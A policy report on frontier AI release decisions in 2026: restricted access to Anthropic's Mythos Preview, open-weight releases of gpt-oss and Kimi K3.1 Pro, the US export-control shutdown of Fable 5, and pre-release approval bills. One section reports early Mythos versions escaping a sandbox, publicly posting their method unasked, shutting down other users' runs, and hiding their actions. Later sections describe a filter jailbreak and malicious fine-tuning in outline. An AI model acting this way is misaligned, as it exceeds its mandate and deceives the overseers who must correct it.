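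Most of those tests measure how well a model exploits flaws. Epoch AI was less sure that the Preview was much better at finding flaws, because earlier models were already good at this and Project Glasswing had greatly increased spending on the search for them. In curl, a heavily audited program, the Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools.

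This supports Anthropic's decision to restrict the model, since writing attacks is the more dangerous skill. But it weakens the claim that defenders needed this model, because they might have found many of the same flaws with public models and a similar budget. The Preview did save them time by raising fewer false alarms and rating the severity of flaws more accurately.

### Was the access fair?

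Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, said the program departed from how companies had released proprietary frontier models. Anthropic chose the participants, and the first group included some of the richest companies in the world. A hospital or a small software firm had no comparable way to check its own systems. Such complaints continued after the June release. Barlow (2026), in *Releasing a model this capable comes with risks*, reported that early users of Fable 5 called it a "preview of AI inequality".

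Anthropic's best defense is that the partners maintain software that billions of people use, so their repairs protect many others. Those repairs do little for organizations that write their own software or are slow to install updates. Anthropic says that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals will probably need access to the most advanced tools.

### The risk from internal use

Keeping the model from the public did not protect Anthropic from the risks of using it internally, which began six weeks before the announcement. The company called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but said it probably also posed the greatest misalignment risk of any of its models, because people give a more capable model harder tasks and watch it less closely.

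The 24-hour review found no evidence of consistent harmful goals. In the following weeks, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. When a researcher asked it to stop one test run, it also shut down everyone else's similar runs. In rare cases, early versions tried to hide what they had done.

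Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky these versions were when it gave them to its staff, and that the review missed the worst behavior. It says that the final version is greatly improved and that the computer in the escape test did not hold the model's weights. The company discovered the problems by monitoring internal use, but by then the model was already working on Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models and to run more tests inside the tools its staff use.

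## gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro: releases that cannot be withdrawn

Anthropic kept the weights of Claude Mythos Preview private, so it could restrict the model to chosen partners and monitor how they used it. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control permanently. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI published those of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. Both companies justified the release partly by comparing their model with those already available.

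### What changes when the weights are public

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot withdraw the copies or make sure that they all receive safety updates. The developer also cannot monitor users, ban them or place filters between them and the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that safeguards inside the model, such as training to refuse harmful requests, are often easy to remove.

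A company that finds a weakness in a hosted model can usually correct it within days or weeks. The same weakness in an open-weight model stays in every copy, so the developer has to find it before release.

Before publishing a model's weights, the developer also has to test how dangerous the model could become if other people retrained it. For earlier open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, developers estimated possible harm by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that a determined attacker would retrain the model first.

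### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to answer this for the larger of the two gpt-oss models before its release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions: whether an attacker could retrain the model until it reached the company's High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

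The researchers imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Soon it rarely refused them, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology problems, with access to web search, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

The biology training raised scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. The retrained model still scored below o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below High, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and it led by one point on the other. On four tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1.

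The cybersecurity training made little difference. The trained model still scored below o3 on every test, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The trained model failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. More hacking practice did not fix these problems, but a later model with better general skills might not have them.

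OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either area. On the second question, the company found that another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. The one clear exception was a new test on laboratory experiments that had gone wrong, in which gpt-oss beat all three open-weight rivals. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add a small amount of biological capability.

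METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang gave OpenAI feedback on the work but could not block the release. OpenAI described its training method only in general terms and did not publish the retrained models. It judged that a general description would be of little use to attackers and would help other developers run similar tests.

### How much the study could rule out

The study may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Its training data was limited and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The researchers also gave the model fairly simple tools, although other teams had obtained better results by having several AI agents share the work.

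An attacker can also try the same task many times. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking puzzles. That many attempts would probably attract attention on a live system, but a well-funded group could make them unnoticed while searching open-source code for flaws.

The comparison with other open-weight models had the opposite bias. OpenAI did not retrain those models, so it probably underestimated what they could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

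Using o3 as a yardstick is more debatable. A month earlier, OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology as a precaution, although in several tests the agent did little better than its predecessors. A model about as capable as o3 was therefore not far below the level at which OpenAI could no longer be sure that a model was not High. OpenAI had some protection against error because it had tested a version deliberately made more dangerous. But because it could not reverse the release, it would have been better to state in advance how large a gap it required.

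### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in its own apps and API on October 23, 2026, and promised to release the weights by November 4, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on November 5 that the weights were available.

During development, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security exercises in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

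Moonshot then measured the effect with an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to write an attack that would run code of its choice. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores for Moonshot's models and for an open-weight model from DeepSeek.

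| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% |

Without the removals, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from one model to the next. The removals cut that rise by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. OpenAI had an even weaker result with gpt-oss. It roughly halved several biology datasets used in training, but the model still did about as well in biology as its general abilities would predict. Removing data seems to have a limited effect when a dangerous skill also draws on useful ones, as hacking draws on programming.

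Moonshot still deserves credit for publishing the comparison, because the figures make its safeguard look fairly weak. Few developers train a model with and without such material and report both scores.

### Which models to compare with

Moonshot did not want open-weight models to extend the frontier of cyber capability. It considered 81% acceptable because, it said, K3.1 Pro remained behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. This is a fairly specific condition based on marginal risk.

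But it compares the models' skills rather than how much help an attacker can get from them. A hosted model may be very good at hacking but refuse most attackers, or its developer may close their accounts. An open-weight model with the same skill gives attackers more help, so even a somewhat less capable one can add risk.

Other open-weight models are a better baseline for this reason. DeepSeek's model was already ahead of the released K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test, which suggests that the release added little. The result changes if an attacker can restore what Moonshot removed, because the version without the removals scored 4.8 points higher than DeepSeek's model. Retraining might not recover all of that skill, or it might produce a model that is even better at hacking. DeepSeek's model could also improve with retraining, so a fair comparison would retrain both, which OpenAI had found too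 much work for its own study.

The choice of test matters too. On December 8, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to perform about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in new simulated attacks on company networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only to selected partners in June.

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. These numbers are too small to show which model is better. Nobody was defending the networks, and neither model broke into the institute's most difficult one. But K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and a successful attack cost about $42.

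Moonshot's claim about proprietary models may still be true of writing attacks on individual programs, which is a different skill from working through a whole network. But the model had already been available to download for a month when the institute published its results. If the results had been worse than Moonshot expected, the company could not have withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded.

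Launching a hosted model first lets outsiders test it before the weights are public. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had tested Kimi K3 this way. Moonshot launched that model on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23. It covered only a selection of tests, and Moonshot did not need the institutes' consent to proceed. A developer that wanted outside evidence could still commit to waiting for such a report before publishing the weights.

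### How small increases add up

Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach a dangerous level even if none of them was a clear leap. Suppose that developers consider a new open-weight model acceptable if it scores at most 5 points more than the best existing one on a test of dangerous skills. The best existing model scores 40, and experts agree that a model scoring 70 would be too dangerous to publish. After *n* releases, the best score can be as high as

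40 + 5*n*

The sixth release can reach 70 without any developer breaking the rule, because each release raises the baseline for the next one. The baseline can fall again if a company withdraws a dangerous hosted model, but not if the model is open-weight, because copies remain in circulation.

A small increase in a benchmark score can also mean a large increase in risk. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. Yet K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of its 41 attempts, while the best closed models did so in 20 of 41 on average. The first open-weight model that can take full control of a target might score only slightly higher than K3.

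In 2026, new releases followed one another within months. GLM-5.2, released in June, reached step 11 of a 32-step simulated attack on average. In July, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. By November, the weights of K3.1 Pro were public.

Developers could avoid the problem by measuring each release against a fixed baseline. If they allowed a total increase of 20 points from the original 40, they would have to stop at 60, however many releases it took. They could also set a limit on absolute risk, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss when it asked whether the model could reach High. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, whereas Moonshot's published argument contains only that kind of comparison.

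A limit on absolute risk works less well if only some developers accept it. If Moonshot had withheld K3.1 Pro, it would have lost users for a small gain in safety, because attackers could still have used DeepSeek's model. The same problem led Anthropic to drop its commitment to pause. The case for waiting is stronger with open weights, however, because a developer can never withdraw a dangerous model after publishing it, whereas waiting three months to find that a model is harmless only delays its release.

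### The case for open weights and the reply

Open weights have considerable benefits. Users can run a model on their own computers without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their work and rely on it not to change. Researchers can study its internal workings, which is necessary for some safety research, including the UK institute's. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, also expect open models to promote competition and to spread decisions about AI among more people.

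They proposed judging misuse risk by what a model adds to existing technology, but found that there was too little research at the time to do this well. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing technology. This weakens confident claims on both sides, including the claim that open-weight models have made attacks much more common.

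Moonshot's main argument was that open access helps defenders, especially people who maintain old software that rarely gets a security review. Many of them had no access to Mythos Preview. The company also thinks such cyber abilities should spread gradually. Price matters to these maintainers as well. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a task cost $6.12 with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6. Both models solved the task reliably.

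Attackers pay the same low price, though, and can act as soon as they find a flaw, whereas defenders have to repair the software and persuade users to install the update. Volunteers who maintain open-source projects were already struggling to keep up with the flaws Anthropic reported to them in the spring, and another tool for finding flaws does little for a project that has nobody to fix them.

Some of the benefits also do not depend on publishing the newest model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) stresses that open release has no "undo" function and considers other ways to achieve the aims of openness. For example, a developer could let outside researchers study the weights on its own computers. That would serve much safety research, but it would not help a company that needs to keep its data private or wants to be independent of the developer.

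Developers could preserve more of the benefits by delaying the release of a model's weights until defenders have had time to fix the most serious flaws using equally capable closed models. Moonshot's three months are a step in this direction, but probably too short given how slowly maintainers fixed the flaws found through Project Glasswing. In July, the UK institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Its December results suggest the gap has since stayed about the same. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

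## US government control of the Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 releases

A company that hosts its own model can withdraw it, and in June 2026 the US government made Anthropic do so. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5, the version without cybersecurity filters. Anthropic shut both models down worldwide. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Ten days before the Commerce Department acted, President Donald Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models.

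### The executive order of June 2

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, came eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides whether a model meets that threshold.

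Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model in development was covered. A developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received the model, and could choose those partners with officials.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. A White House official later cited this clause as a bar on any such requirement, but it only stops officials from using the order itself as authority for one. Section 5 expressly preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws, and these include the power to control exports.

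### The shutdown and the terms of return

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. From then on, the company needed a license to let any foreign national, including its own employees, use the two models inside or outside the United States. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available.

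On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to get this permission. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

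*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) gives the terms from a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which Reuters had seen. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

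Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists further promises, some of which continue earlier work. The company will give officials early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also assign staff to help government testers and provide computing power for their research.

### How export law reached users inside the country

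The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which goods and technologies need an export license. It can impose a license requirement on one company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately, without public consultation. BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The breadth of the Anthropic letter was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

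Export law can also apply when nothing leaves the country. If a company in California shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer who is not a permanent US resident, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export.

The government never published its letter, but Bloomberg did on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the provisions the letter cites. One concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, so it is an odd basis for barring a Canadian hospital or a British student. Another allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which seems a better fit.

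The bigger legal difficulty is that using a hosted model may not be an export at all. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

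The government could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. According to the Harvard essay, this argument would probably fail because the rules on deemed exports exclude finished programs, even though programmers can laboriously reconstruct source code from them. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that an answer might itself count as controlled technology if it helps someone build a controlled cyber tool. But the letter named the two models, not particular kinds of answer.

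Rozenshtein, writing a day before the letter became public, considered the legal basis plausible. The Harvard essay, written with access to the letter's text, calls it "novel and uncertain". A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23. The department lifted the controls a week later, so a court may no longer need to rule on the legal basis.

Even if the order was lawful, it addressed the danger poorly. It applied only to foreigners, although an American criminal could have used the same technique to get past Fable 5's filters. Everyone lost access only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. A company that could sort them would have kept serving Americans, including any attackers among them.

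The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, objects that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. The objection is stronger for open-weight models than for Fable 5, which is hosted, because every request to a hosted model passes through computers that its developer controls or rents.

### The dispute over the security finding

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's filters. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the technique made a cyber weapon operable. According to Rozenshtein's summary of Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused.

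Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. On June 30, the company added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail its first statement had left out. Anthropic then gave the same task to other models. Three less capable ones, including GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same exploit, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

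If those tests were fair, what Amazon found added almost no risk by itself. But the filters held back much stronger attack skills, and someone might have extended this narrow bypass to reach them. Neither side has published a test of whether that was possible. The bypass also does not explain the ban on Mythos 5, which had no cybersecurity filters to get around and went only to selected partners.

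In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reported that, when asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The two accounts are hard to reconcile without CAISI's results. Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the rules for such letters did not require them to.

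Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

The dispute arose partly because nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be before a developer or government should act. Anthropic has since proposed four criteria and is developing them with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The last column applies them to Amazon's finding as Anthropic describes it.

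| Criterion | A jailbreak scores high if | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It gives even experts much more help than existing tools | Low, since weaker models did the same |
| Breadth | It works for many kinds of attack | Probably low |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes little effort to turn into an attack | Unclear |
| Discoverability | Attackers already know it or can easily find it | Probably high, since programmers often ask for such fixes |

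The result depends on how one combines the scores, which Anthropic's outline does not specify. Adding them could make an easily found jailbreak look moderately serious even if it gave attackers nothing new. It would be better to set a minimum capability gain first and use the other criteria to decide how quickly to respond.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices wanted OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. The preview began the next day with about 20 organizations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* explains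 that the administration wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments got the model.

OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.6 was below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on Firefox and on Chromium, the software underlying Google's Chrome browser, the model found flaws and components of an attack but did not produce a complete attack on its own. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives the remaining uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the company had been planning an open launch, so the government's request was probably the deciding reason. OpenAI said it accepted the limits as the quickest route to a wide release, but that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and defenders.

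CAISI then ran more tests, while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman also talked with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and said OpenAI had made many changes along the way. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release the model. Axios published *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) the next day, and OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9.

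A White House official denied that there had been any clearance, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." This may well be legally true, since OpenAI could have gone ahead without breaking any rule that applied to it at the time. But the company waited, having seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

### What CAISI tests and whether it can block a release

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a scientific agency within the Commerce Department. CAISI announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. In May 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the first two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk.

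The new agreements cover testing before release, assessments afterward and security research, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI assesses models for capabilities that matter for national security. For Fable 5, it also tested how well the safeguards withstood attack. Tom's Hardware reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May, some of them on unreleased models.

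Participation is voluntary, and CAISI cannot block a release. Its work is formally external review, but its findings can reach BIS, which is in the same department and has shown that it can take a model off the market. According to S&P Global, Kessler said at the July hearing that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model if its maker bypassed the voluntary process. A company that released a model after a bad result from CAISI would therefore be taking a considerable risk.

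CAISI has a smaller formal role under the June order than this suggests. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, and the order only requires officials to consult CAISI's parent agency on the tests and the framework.

### The unpublished framework

On August 3, the White House announced that it had completed the voluntary framework on time but would not release it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies the cyber tests but not the framework. An official replied that the government did not have to "broadcast" the framework just because it was unclassified.

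Public knowledge of the framework comes mostly from people who attended briefings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. During the 30-day review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Officials from several agencies would take part. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the tests more relevant but leaves less time to fix problems.

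Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that companies could not photograph or scan the final text at an August meeting and have largely had to rely on memory. One source summarized the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". Many smaller developers were not at the meetings, and Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners.

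The cyber tests are kept secret for good reason. If developers knew the exact tasks, they could train a model to do badly on them, or the tasks could leak into training data and make the scores meaningless. These risks do not justify withholding the procedure, because an attacker gains nothing from knowing which agency makes the decision, how long it may take or how a company can appeal.

On September 9, advocacy groups urged Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) whether it would prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could limit outside testing, because Britain's AI Security Institute had examined both Mythos Preview and Fable 5.

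The framework also leaves out open models. An American company could publish the weights of a model as capable as GPT-5.6 without a review, and neither the company nor the government could recall them. If the government can review only some models before release, it should start with the ones nobody can withdraw. Officials may have wanted to avoid holding back American open models while Chinese companies kept publishing theirs.

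### Is this licensing without a statute?

Conner, a vice president at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the fullest case that the government is in effect licensing models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps now let the government decide the standards for a model, who gets it early and when the public may have it. The export order is an implicit threat to every developer that declines to cooperate.

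Kessler's remark about BIS's tools is the best evidence for this view, because it connects the voluntary framework to a compulsory power. The arrangement still differs from ordinary licensing, under which a drug company, for example, must apply for approval of every new medicine. An AI developer may release a model without asking and will often hear nothing from the government. That gives developers more freedom but makes it harder for them to know when they need the government's consent.

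Conner is most worried about favoritism. Officials could secretly name one political party a trusted partner before an election and refuse the other, or delay one company's model while a rival's goes ahead. These examples are hypothetical, but Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought limits on military use, and the Pentagon later declared it a supply chain risk. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the export order as further punishment.

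The restrictions on GPT-5.6 weaken the retaliation explanation, since OpenAI had no comparable conflict with the administration. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order that disabled a product already in use. Anthropic's reported refusal to withdraw Fable 5 may explain the difference. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot rule out retaliation, and the government cannot easily disprove it.

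The case for fast executive action starts with the lack of any law from Congress for this situation. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues that if officials believe a jailbreak gives foreign attackers dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and examine the technical evidence afterward. Officials can reverse a mistaken suspension but not a successful attack on a power grid. Public rulemaking would have taken far longer than the 18 days the controls lasted. Even Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

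This argument supports a power to suspend a model for a few days. It does much less to justify keeping the reasons secret once the model is offline. The government could have published a summary of its finding within a week, leaving out the technique itself, and given Anthropic a formal way to contest it. An emergency power with a short time limit would also have put pressure on officials to test their concern quickly. Anthropic itself supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that it rests on a statute and a transparent process. (Several bills in Congress would create such a power.)

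### The senators' letter

On August 3, five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials to ask how the administration makes these decisions. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) contains nine questions and requests answers within 30 days. The senators asked which standards and legal powers the government uses, who decides, and how a company can present evidence or appeal. They also asked how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak or a fixable flaw from an unacceptable capability, which was the main dispute over Fable 5.

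The senators accepted that the government might have had real security concerns. Their main objection was that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models. Part of their evidence was that a Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension, which is weak support because share prices rise for many reasons.

The senators also pointed out that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the July break-in because American models refused to help with the forensic work. They suspected that American companies were making their filters too strict out of fear of the government. The Fable 5 case gives this some support, since Anthropic's new filter blocked harmless programming requests more often.

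### Releases since September

The first major test of the new arrangements was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3 after rating it Critical in cybersecurity. That rating made it a strong candidate for meeting the government's threshold. Axios reported that OpenAI itself had slowed the release to add safety tests. The model then went to selected organizations before the general public, much as GPT-5.6 had, but this time OpenAI set the stages under its own program.

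A month after the framework was completed, companies still did not know basic details, such as how to contact the government about a new model and who would review it. The framework also had no process for reporting incidents to the public, although OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. The White House said it was still working with the industry on how to apply the framework.

The framework covers only closed models, so it did not apply to Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November. On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and presented this as its own decision. The June order does not require the government or a company to announce a review, so the public may not learn whether officials have examined a model or asked for changes unless either the government or the company discloses it.

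## Proposed US laws on approval before release

The Commerce Department used export rules to take Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 because no US law dealt directly with dangerous AI models. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, in which Rep. Lieu's office announces a bill to require a shutdown mechanism in AI systems, calls this an awkward use of the law. Five other proposals would give the government a clearer role in release decisions.

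| Proposal | Who is behind it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | In a Senate committee since September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan (Democrat), at first with Jay Obernolte (Republican) | First version dated July 2026; Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte as a formal partner |
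| Anthropic's draft bill | Anthropic | Leaked in October 2026; the company has promised changes |
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Discussion draft, released December 2 |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Announced December 3 |

None of these proposals is law. This Congress ends in early January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Progress has been slow even for less ambitious bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September.

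The proposals differ mainly in what happens if the government does nothing, and US law already contains three models for this. A company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. A company can start testing an experimental drug on people 30 days after applying to the agency, unless the agency objects. Two large companies that want to merge can usually do so after a waiting period unless the government persuades a court to stop them.

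### Approval for every covered release

The MONITOR Act would treat advanced AI models much like new drugs, requiring developers to get approval before release, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They think this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess developers, would do the evaluations.

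Under this design the developer has to make the case for release, and an official who is unsure can wait. A delay is much harder for the developer to challenge than a refusal. Congress could set a deadline after which the developer may proceed, but an agency that missed it would lose its power to block the release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a framework with such a deadline, in which CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, must evaluate a model before release but cannot block it. The developer can go ahead if CAISI misses the deadline, so the strength of the rule depends on CAISI's staffing.

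The Hawley-Blumenthal bill resembles licensing, but it seems to require developers to comply with a federal testing program rather than obtain a license before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the Energy Department would test any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Those that did not comply could not release a covered model, even as open weights.

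That condition covers only the developer's cooperation, so a developer that cooperated fully and received an alarming report could apparently still release the model. The bill's sponsors wanted to gather evidence before setting permanent rules. The text introduced in the U.S. Senate would require the department to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including licensing requirements, within 360 days. The department would also have to develop oversight options, up to nationalization, in case superintelligence seemed likely. MIRI, a research institute that considers superintelligence an extreme danger, welcomed this in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* as a sign that the sponsors took the subject seriously.

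A developer that broke the rules would pay at least $1 million a day, or $365 million over a full year. Biometric Update says this would deter even the largest companies, but one that spends billions on each generation of models might pay that much to get ahead.

### Release unless the government objects

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The act would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider the act the strongest of the three bills now under discussion.

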